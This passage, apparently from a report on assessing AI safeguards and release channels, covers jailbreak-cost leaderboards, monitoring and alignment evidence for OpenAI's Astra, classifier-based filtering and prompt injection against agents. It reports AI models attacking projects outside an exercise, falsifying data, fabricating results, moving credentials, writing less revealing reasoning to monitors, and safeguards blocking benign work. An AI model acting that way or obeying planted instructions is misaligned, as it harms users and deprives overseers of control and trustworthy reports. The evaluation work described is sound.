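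FAR.AI, the research organisation that argued for reporting tests from before and after safeguards, has applied a measure of this kind to real products. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports how much an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or cyberattacks. The testers sent several hundred thousand prompts and ran the same attacks on every model.

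| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all the fields tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 if one exists |

The weakest model cost less than a hundredth as much to break as the two strongest. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other companies already run defences against each class. It has published a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* based on those defences, so a company that falls below the standard can't easily argue that better defences were unknown.

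The figures are better evidence that safeguards are weak than that they are strong. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It tested a representative set of attacks, held some back, and assumed an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, involving an expert increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The $14,000 figure is only an estimate of the least that an attacker using these tools would spend, and a well-funded group could afford far more.

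The leaderboard doesn't measure what an attacker gains by jailbreaking a model. A $58 jailbreak of a model that knows little virology may be less dangerous than a $20,000 jailbreak of one that could replace a virologist. Jailbreak prices are most useful for comparing models of similar ability, or for checking whether a developer's safeguards are improving as fast as its models. All four models were current in July 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since released more capable ones.

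Attackers can choose which model to target, so the difficulty of misuse depends on whichever sufficiently capable model is easiest to exploit. One company's strong safeguards still keep its own model out of attackers' reach, which matters more when that model can do something the others can't. This was Astra's position in September.

### The decision to release GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra to the public despite its Critical rating for cybersecurity. In its threat model, OpenAI considered both malicious users and harmful actions Astra might take without being asked. The worst outcomes it considered included an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software and the disruption of critical infrastructure.

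Against malicious users, OpenAI relied on all three claims. For robustness, it cited the 91.5% refusal rate mentioned earlier, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With Astra's production safeguards also in place, previously reported jailbreaks produced no successful attacks on the ExploitBench test. Four private companies that specialise in attacking AI systems found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though they had more information about the safeguards than ordinary customers get.

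OpenAI monitors conversations with a fast classifier that flags dangerous subjects and a second model that reasons about the flagged conversations and decides whether to block the response. It may restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly come close to breaking its rules. It also limits access based on trust. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking abilities, and OpenAI planned to include vetted defenders later.

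OpenAI also disclosed that its own searches found new jailbreaks that drew out help with building attacks, and that it added protections against them. It expects any model of this kind to have some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. This amounts to a claim about how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards, but OpenAI doesn't estimate that effort. The nearest figure is the computing it used in one part of its automated search, an estimated 200,000 hours on a standard type of AI chip. That measures the defender's effort, and an outside attacker could get lucky sooner or need much longer.

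OpenAI has a weaker case that Astra itself won't take harmful actions. It relies mainly on the model's alignment and treats monitoring as a second layer. OpenAI concedes that the monitor may miss misbehaviour, and that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes because it runs alongside the agent's work instead of approving each action first. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. If this trend continues in later models, OpenAI expects to have significantly less confidence that its current monitoring would detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour.

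The evidence for Astra's alignment is encouraging but mixed. Besides the honeypot test described earlier, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

When the AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated world, Astra sometimes attacked simulated open-source projects that were outside the exercise. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute doesn't know how much Astra's suspicion that the setting was simulated affected its behaviour.

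Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one test. But Astra mentioned that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much it reasoned, so Apollo doesn't treat the low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence in either direction.

Like the two filters, these layers may share a blind spot. OpenAI's monitor judged the replayed coding tasks by reading the model's reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less, so some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could come from worse visibility rather than better behaviour. Less revealing reasoning would also weaken the monitoring meant to catch what the alignment tests missed. However, monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the loss of visibility is partial.

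OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient, on the recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders can read the results in the system card but not the full Safeguards Report, which contains information that could help attackers. It is reasonable to keep the details of a jailbreak secret, but harder to justify leaving out of the public summary the pass marks that OpenAI's staff set for each safeguard. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a result passed easily or only just.

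### Credit that belongs to limited ability

A release can also turn out well because the model wasn't able to do much harm, which makes it easy to give the safeguards undeserved credit. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, examined this problem in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which considered Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July.

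Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

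The review was relatively lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed no conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing it. A deeper investigation might have found evidence in Anthropic's favour. Still, the examples withheld from the public version lowered the reviewers' opinion of the monitoring, which suggests that outsiders would have given it too much credit.

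If METR is right, Anthropic can reuse little of this part of its argument for a more capable model. Good safeguards can be retested and used with the next model, but an argument that a model is unable to cause harm fails once a model becomes able to. Models may already be getting closer to that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

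A year without incidents is poor evidence about safeguards for the same reason. If Larch couldn't have helped anyone build a weapon, the absence of weapons isn't evidence of whether its filters work. A developer can learn more by testing the safeguards against a stronger attacker, or by having testers play the part of a model that is trying to cause harm. OpenAI's framework suggests the second method for testing its oversight of agents.

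### The price in blocked work

Stronger safeguards also stop more legitimate work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested Astra with its biology safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. The rate of missed dangerous requests roughly halved, while the rate of blocked benign ones rose almost fivefold.

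Whether this is a good trade depends on how rare dangerous requests are. If one in 10,000 biology requests comes from someone who would do harm, and SecureBio's rates apply to all biology requests, then out of a million requests Astra blocks about 17 more dangerous ones than its predecessor and about 37,000 more honest ones. That is roughly 2,200 honest requests for each dangerous one. If a refusal costs an honest scientist $100, the change is worthwhile only if blocking each extra dangerous request prevents more than about $220,000 of harm on average. Refusing to help make a virus spread more easily prevents far more harm than that, but refusing to answer routine questions about toxins probably doesn't. The true cost is lower if SecureBio's benign requests were more borderline than ordinary ones.

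Cybersecurity defenders often need to do what attackers do. For example, a security team may build a small working attack to prove that a flaw is real and needs urgent repair. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a form of trust-based access. Trust-based access therefore removes most of the safeguards' burden on defenders who qualify, but not on everyone else, including small firms and hobbyists who haven't applied or can't prove who they are.

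Monitoring for misaligned behaviour can interrupt people whose work has no obvious connection to hacking. OpenAI warned before the launch that its checks might slow, pause or stop long-running agents by mistake. Users of ChatGPT or the company's coding agent may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. OpenAI expected the launch safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants, and plans to reduce unnecessary interruptions over time.

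Reports on safeguards should therefore include what the safeguards block by mistake. GovAI recommends that companies publish false-positive rates on benign requests alongside results for each category of biological risk. It also recommends that they assess safeguards separately for each major way they offer a model, since vetted researchers and the general public may get different protections.

### Releases that had to wait

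A developer that takes these arguments seriously will sometimes find that they fail, and will have to hold a model back. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks while it strengthened and tested its safeguards. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped certain training for two weeks. It paused some large training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

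OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

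The GPT-6.1 Astra case is useful evidence about OpenAI's process because it shows that the alignment tests could stop a product the company had already scheduled. If a company releases every model it tests, outsiders can't tell whether its standards are demanding or whether it adjusts them to fit the results. The case doesn't show that the pass mark was high enough, because a model that passes may just be better at recognising a test.

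On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. OpenAI's two-week pause had followed a break-in by its own models, but Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay.

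## One model, several release channels

A company that withholds a model from the general public can still offer it in other ways. People may use the same model through a chat app, an API, a fine-tuning service, an agent, a programme for vetted users or a download. Each *release channel* gives users different kinds of control over the model and gives the company different ways to restrict its use.

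Suppose Larch's developer tests it on 100 hacking tasks, such as breaking into a copy of a small firm's network. The helpful-only version completes 20 tasks without scaffolding and 55 with the best available scaffolding, which puts Larch over the developer's capability threshold of 50. That rating applies to the weights, so it is the same for every release channel. The developer still has to work out how many of the 55 tasks a criminal could complete through each channel, what obstacles they would face, and whether the company could reverse its decision to release.

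### Larch through six channels

In Larch Chat, Larch has no terminal for running attack tools. The bare score of 20 still understates the danger, because a patient user can run the commands on another computer and paste the results back, doing by hand what scaffolding does automatically. Suppose testers complete 30 tasks this way. The company keeps all its safeguards and can tighten any of them the same afternoon, so release is reasonable if the safeguards hold up under attack.

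API customers write their own scaffolding, so the developer should assume they can reach 55. Refusals, the filter and monitoring still work because every request passes through the company's servers. But Larch Chat's standing instructions don't apply, and the company may see only its customer's account, not the people who use the customer's product. The company can close the account later, but it can't take back what Larch has already produced. Someone could train another model on a large number of Larch's answers, which is called *distillation*, and keep part of Larch's ability after losing access.

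With fine-tuning access, customers send in examples and the company trains a copy of Larch on them. This can weaken the model's refusals and also add to its skill. Suppose testers who fine-tune Larch on published attacks raise its score to 63. The copies stay on the company's servers, where the filter still covers them and the company can delete them, but the filter may work less well on a copy that has learned to phrase its answers unusually. The company could offer fine-tuning to known customers and screen their training data, but it shouldn't open this channel to everyone.

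If the company sells an agent with a terminal and a browser, a novice doesn't have to build the scaffolding. But the company's monitor can read each command Larch issues, which may reveal an attack that no single prompt would. Because stopping a running agent doesn't undo the theft of a database, the company should wait to release the agent until its monitor can reliably interrupt an attack in progress. It also has to test the agent's permissions and sandbox separately.

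Vetted access removes most refusals and filters for security firms that need to work without them. The remaining protection comes from vetting, account security and monitoring. A small first group makes sense because the company can check each applicant properly and watch how they use Larch.

Once the weights are available to download, the company has no way to stop anyone or to reverse the release.

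| Channel | What users can change | Tasks within an attacker's reach | Safeguards that survive | Can the company undo it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Prompt and a few settings | About 30 | All | Yes, except for answers already given | Release if the safeguards pass their tests |
| API | Instructions, tools, number of attempts | 55 | Refusals, filter, monitoring of accounts | Mostly; distilled copies remain | Release if the safeguards hold against attackers with strong scaffolding |
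| Fine-tuning | The behaviour of a private copy | 63 | Filter, monitoring, screening of training data | Mostly; the company can delete the copies | Known customers only |
| Agent | The goal, and permissions within limits | 55, even for novices | All, plus monitoring of each action | The company can stop the agent but not reverse its actions | Wait until monitoring can interrupt an attack |
| Vetted access | Much the same as the API | 55, with few refusals | Vetting, account security, monitoring | Yes, by closing accounts | A small group first |
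| Downloadable weights | Everything | 63, and rising as tools improve | None that users can't remove | No | Don't release |

The verdicts also depend on each other, because attackers can choose the channel. A strict filter in Larch Chat achieves little if the API has a loose one, and publishing the weights would make the other five verdicts almost irrelevant.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

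In June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend important software, through the Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the two as configurations of a single model.

Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier AI model development. For cybersecurity, a detector monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user. The API blocks the request by default and gives a reason, but developers can arrange for another model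 to answer.

According to Anthropic, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. But most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so a biologist would have triggered the safeguards far more often than average. They also intervened in 20.9% of attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of ordinary technical work on a command line.

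| Test (score, %) | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |

On three of these tests, the safeguards barely lowered the score. On Terminal-Bench, they removed 3.7 points of Mythos 5's 5.3-point lead over Opus 4.8. That loss is surprisingly large, because Fable would have lost only about 1.1 points if Opus had scored its usual average on the 20.9% of attempts it took over. Perhaps the classifiers fired mostly on the tasks where Mythos had the biggest lead, or perhaps Opus does worse when it takes over a half-finished task. Chance may also explain part of the loss, since the test has only 89 tasks, with five attempts at each. Anthropic gave no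 score for Fable on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of work.

### What the classifiers held back

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for dangerous abilities with the safeguards off. One test asked models to turn known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, so a user whose request goes to Opus gets much less help. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, but only after an average of 27 turns, so Fable had already done some of the work.

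Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. This claim is fair for building attacks but too strong for hacking as a whole. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description, Opus scored 78.1% and Mythos 83.8%. Anthropic's narrower conclusion is that Fable gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8, which people could already use.

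That conclusion holds only while the classifiers work. The UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get Fable through several steps of an attack, though they couldn't reliably complete a long one before the launch. Anthropic expected its defences to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts and planned to repair them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak. That plan makes sense for a product on the company's own servers but would be useless for a downloadable model.

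Much of the other evidence came from testing Opus 4.8 rather than Fable. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 and found no universal jailbreak. Only 2,000 attempts, all unsuccessful, were against Fable itself. The detector uses a particular model's internal activity, so Anthropic had to train a separate detector for Opus, and it acknowledged that the two systems weren't identical.

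The chat app and the API differed too. In Anthropic's tests, Fable responded harmlessly to 96.94% of harmful requests sent through the API without standing instructions, and to 98.51% with the standing instructions for Anthropic's chat app. The share of harmful answers therefore roughly halved, while the refusal rate for acceptable requests on sensitive subjects rose from 0.01% to 0.49%. Someone who tested only the app would overestimate how well the API resists ordinary harmful requests.

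### Who could use which version

At launch, existing Glasswing partners could move to Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a programme for selected biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. The names don't make these settings clear. Anthropic's launch post calls the biologists' version Fable 5 in one place and Mythos 5 in another. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for developers, states that Mythos 5 doesn't include the classifiers, whereas the launch post describes safeguards lifted "in some areas". An assessor should therefore ask which classifiers were active on the account under test.

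Anthropic also keeps all traffic from both versions for 30 days, including business customers' data. It uses the records to detect attacks spread over many requests and to reduce mistaken blocks. Some businesses may not want a supplier to keep their data, a drawback of the release that a refusal rate doesn't measure.

Anthropic kept changing Fable 5's safeguards while the weights stayed the same. By 11 June, two days after the launch, it had replaced its safeguard against using Fable to develop frontier AI models. The original safeguard altered the model's abilities as it ran, while the replacement sent requests to Opus. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a later update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced mistaken blocks. Fable 5.1 used a new model that was better at hacking, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would still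 block some harmless work, though they made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch. Fable 5.2 followed in November, again with a Mythos counterpart.

### The June withdrawal

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night. A company that doesn't know its users' nationalities can hardly block only foreign nationals. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

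*US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) reports that the department was concerned that the models were susceptible to jailbreaking and that hostile users could exploit them. The department withdrew the order in a letter dated 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Anthropic had added more safeguards in the meantime, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

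The order formally concerned models, but it applied to two named versions of a service that foreign customers used on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic wasn't sending anyone the weights. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement that exporters no longer needed a licence for "the Mythos or Fable models". The same announcement mentions "deemed" exports, a legal term that covers giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States.

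The reason for the order also had more to do with the products than with the weights. Fable 5 relied on its classifiers to keep dangerous abilities from the public, so a jailbreak that got around them mattered. Glasswing's partners already had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so a way past Fable's cyber classifiers would have given them little new. Lutnick based the reversal on the "diversion risks" that the two models "now" presented, the risk that they would reach the wrong users. That is a judgment about deployment, and it changed in 18 days with no announced change to the weights.

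If jailbreaks of Fable were the only concern, a narrower order could have left Mythos available to vetted defenders. Including Mythos makes more sense if the department was also worried about what the weights could do for any foreign user. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the original order cited national security. A developer can do much less to address a ground that broad than to fix a named weakness and pass a set test.

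### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI took a different route in November, when it trained a separate model for vetted users. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as a tool for finding and confirming exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. It is a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, so its weights differ from Astra's. Stealing Astra's weights therefore wouldn't give someone GPT-6 Cyber, whereas stealing Fable's would also give them Mythos. The tuning also means that results from tests of Astra's ability and behaviour can't be assumed to apply to GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI published a separate system card for it.

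OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two access tiers in August, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Blue covers OpenAI's general-purpose models, with guardrails adapted to authorised defensive work. GPT-6 Cyber requires the stricter Red tier and a further model-specific approval, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*. Organisations must also use single sign-on and more than one form of identification at login. The Next Web lists identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal declarations among the conditions for Daybreak. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reported that only a few customers had access to GPT-6 Cyber at first, because of concern that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

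OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), gives these results:

| Test | GPT-6 Cyber | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Known Linux flaws turned into working attacks | 948 | 166 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| ExploitGym, attacks on a specified flaw | 48.5% | 32.1% (GPT-5.6 Cyber) |

GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and built attacks for 948 of them, or 55%. It also found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. OpenAI used the same scaffolding for both models in the Linux comparison, so better tools don't explain the increase from GPT-5.6 Sol's 166 attacks to 948. But GPT-6 Cyber has both a newer underlying model and extra security training. Only a score for ordinary Astra in the same scaffolding could show how much the security training added, and that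 figure would help most in deciding whether GPT-6 Cyber needs a stricter tier than Astra.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Astra was already Critical, so the top rating covers both a model open to anyone and one open only to selected customers. The rating can't explain this difference in access, which must depend on how well each version's safeguards work and what honest users need from it.

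### Why open weights have only their abilities to rely on

Because users can strip the safeguards from a downloadable model, its ratings before and after safeguards are practically the same, and good results from the developer's own chat app or API don't apply to it. The developer's main remaining option is to make the weights themselves less capable. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement since then.

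The effect was probably so small because hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can read unfamiliar code, work out why it crashes and test a repair already has much of what it needs to attack the code. A developer can't remove those skills without ruining the model for its customers. Knowledge of particular attack methods is easier to remove, but users can put it back by fine-tuning the model on published attacks or by giving it a search tool.

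Suppose the same method worked equally well on Larch and reduced its score by about a tenth, from 55 to 49, just under the threshold of 50. Before publishing the weights, the developer should fine-tune the filtered model on public hacking material, as a hostile user could, and run the tasks again with the best scaffolding. If Larch recovered just two tasks, it would be back over the threshold. Even if it did not, a result this close would be a poor basis for an irreversible decision, because the score of 55 was only a lower bound.

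Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. A gap like this is useful if the developer uses it to run such tests, because it can still fix or withdraw the model before people can download the weights. Twelve days may be enough to find obvious problems, but GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much people can improve a model's scaffolding in the weeks after a launch.

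### Risk relative to models already public

Developers of open models often argue that a release should be judged by how much it adds to what people can already do. If a criminal can download a model that completes 60 of the hacking tasks, blocking downloads of Larch, which completes 55, doesn't protect anyone. But it hurts honest users, such as a hospital that wants to check its own software without sending the code to another company. On this view, a fixed threshold is arbitrary once models that anyone can download have passed it.

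The argument is sound but limited. Developers of closed models use it too. Anthropic, for example, judged Fable's hacking help by comparison with Opus 4.8. It also thought that a determined state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biology abilities without the safeguards, such as by stealing the weights, but it didn't assess that risk as higher than for other generally available models. That comparison covers how easily a model could be stolen but not how capable the stolen model would be, and Mythos 5 would give a thief more if the other models were less capable.

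Comparing total scores can also hide what a release adds. Suppose the public model completes 60 tasks and Larch 55, but only 45 are the same. An attacker who has both models can complete

60 + 55 − 45 = 70 tasks

Larch therefore adds ten, although its own score is lower. It could also add risk by doing the same tasks more cheaply or on an ordinary laptop, since more people could then afford to attempt them.

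A second problem is that small increases add up. Suppose developers agree that anyone may publish a model that completes up to four more tasks than the best public model. If the best public model starts at 20 tasks, ten releases could raise that to 60 without anyone breaking the rule. Each developer would be right that its own release had added little, but together they would have passed the threshold. A fixed baseline avoids this, which is a good reason for OpenAI to define its High biology level by comparison with the tools of 2021.

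The comparison model also has to remain available. On 11 June 2026, the developer of an open model could have pointed out that the public already had access to Fable 5, but that access was gone a day later. A company can withdraw or repair a hosted model, so its availability is a weak reason to publish weights that nobody can recall. The relative argument is much stronger when the other model's weights are already public and testers have tried equally hard to elicit the full capabilities of both models.

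The decision to publish Larch's weights should depend on the ten tasks that only Larch can do. If they are minor variations on tasks the other model already handles, publishing Larch would change little. But if the public model is good at moving through a network and poor at getting into one, and the ten tasks are all break-ins, an attacker with both models could carry out whole attacks that neither model could manage alone. In that case, the developer should keep the weights private.

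## Assessing an agent that can act

Larch's developer held back its agent because the developer can stop a running agent but can't reverse what it has done. A chatbot's bad advice has no effect until somebody follows it, but an agent that can browse, run code, spend money or alter files acts directly, so a mistake or an attack can do damage before anyone sees it. More people can also cause that damage, including strangers without an account.

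### Where the harm comes from

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could use a web browser, run code in a terminal and read connected accounts such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) groups the product's risks by source. The user may ask for something harmful. The agent may make a mistake, such as buying the wrong product or typing private details into an online form. Or an outsider may plant instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, an attack called *prompt injection*.

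Prompt injection works because a model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. Markers can show where each part begins, but only training makes the model treat the page as information and not as orders. Suppose a hospital ward connects a Larch agent to its shared inbox, and a stranger sends an email with a hidden instruction to forward the latest discharge letters. A nurse would ignore or report the instruction, but Larch might obey it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes the technique as social engineering, which includes phishing.

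A safeguard against one of these causes may do nothing about another. Refusal training does little against the hidden line, because the ward's staff asked for nothing harmful. Asking the user to confirm payments doesn't stop a fraudster, who will confirm them. The system card lists confirmations as a defence against injections and mistakes, but not against harmful requests.

The agent can also take actions that nobody asked for. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, OpenAI reported in its card for GPT-5.6 that GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5. These included deleting infrastructure, fabricating results and moving credentials. OpenAI attributed the increase to greater persistence. Persistence also helps a model finish long tasks, so a better score on long tasks is a reason to test again for unauthorised actions.

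### Listing what the agent can do and reach

The assessor should first list the actions the agent can take, the permissions that limit them, the credentials it holds and the inputs that outsiders can write. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) recommends listing actions instead of tools. Many tools do the same thing, and a single connection to a code-hosting site may let an agent both read and change code.

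Khoo and colleagues' framework also covers how each part of the system could fail. The agent may fail by itself, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool may malfunction. Assessors can easily overlook tools, but a tool that carries out privileged actions without checking who asked for them is dangerous even if the agent behaves well. To keep the list of risks manageable, they suggest including only those that research or past cases support. That is sensible for familiar products, but for a new kind of agent it would leave out failures that nobody has seen yet.

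An inventory for the ward's agent might look like this:

| Action | Limit | Credential | Who else can influence it | Can the ward undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and send email | A nurse approves each message to an outside address | The ward's email account | Anyone who writes to the ward | No, once sent |
| Read and edit patient records | Current patients only | An account of its own | Anyone whose letters staff scan into the records | Yes, if somebody notices |
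| Order supplies | $200 per order | The ward's purchasing card | Suppliers, through their web pages | Usually, before delivery |
| Run code on spreadsheets | Sandbox with no network | None | Whoever made the spreadsheet | Yes |

The rows are more worrying in combination. A stranger can write to the inbox, and the agent can read patient records and send email, so a stranger may be able to obtain those records. The nurse's approval is the main barrier to this, so it deserves the most testing.

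The inventory should also include credentials the agent could find and any service its sandbox depends on. It also needs a date. At launch, OpenAI turned off ChatGPT agent's memory so that planted instructions couldn't extract stored data, and said it might revisit the decision. The AI Agent Index's later entry, *ChatGPT Agent*, lists access to chat history and stored memories. If that applies to the agent and not only to ordinary ChatGPT, injection tests from the launch don't cover the later product.

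### Rating a launch instead of a model

OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework to the launch of ChatGPT agent and, as a precaution, treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but its earlier models were already close to the threshold. It argued that several small increases could together push a model past it.

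Outside tests suggest that the agent's tools helped it on some tasks. SecureBio found that the agent performed about as well as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, except on tasks that benefit from finding and combining many sources, where it did better. On ten hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Ten questions are too few to measure the gain precisely. In cybersecurity, the agent did about as well as o3 and stayed below the High threshold, but OpenAI mainly compared the two with web browsing turned off, so those results don't show how much browsing would have added.

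Partway through SecureBio's tests, the agent stopped carrying out long chains of searches and began answering after a single short reasoning step, and its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. Anyone testing a live product can run into a similar problem, so testers of hosted agents should record when each run took place and repeat a few easy questions throughout. A sudden failure on those questions suggests that the product has changed.

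An agent with web access may find the answers to a test online. OpenAI calls this *contamination* and warns that it inflates scores meant to measure reasoning. But in a threat model about novices, looking things up is part of the help the agent gives them. Testers can block sites that publish the test's answers while leaving the rest of the web available.

### Testing the model in plain scaffolding

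The first test of an agent's behaviour should use the model that users will get, in the minimum software that lets its tools work, without filters, approvals or network limits. The result shows how much the model contributes to safety when all the safeguards around it fail. A separate test of ability should use a helpful-only version, as for any other model.

OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent's resistance to prompt injection in roughly this way, and says the results don't cover the agent's other protections.

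| Planted instructions | ChatGPT agent resisted | Operator with o3 resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Artificially generated attacks on web pages, read as text | 99.5% | Not reported |
| Attacks based on testers' findings, seen through the visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Attempts to steal data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Attempts to steal data that the agent would first have to fetch | 67% | 75% |

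In the last row, the agent failed a third of the time, and it did worse than its predecessor on both kinds of theft, though the first row alone might suggest that OpenAI had nearly solved the problem. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the agent wouldn't fail on a third of ordinary web pages, but an attacker can choose hard cases too. ChatGPT agent also refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, compared with 98% for Operator with o3.

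A model's resistance to planted text also depends on how the text arrives. NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 against injections through connectors, which link a model to outside accounts. It scored 0.910 when the text came through function calls, in which the model asks a program to run an operation and reads the result. An assessor should therefore test each untrusted input in the inventory separately.

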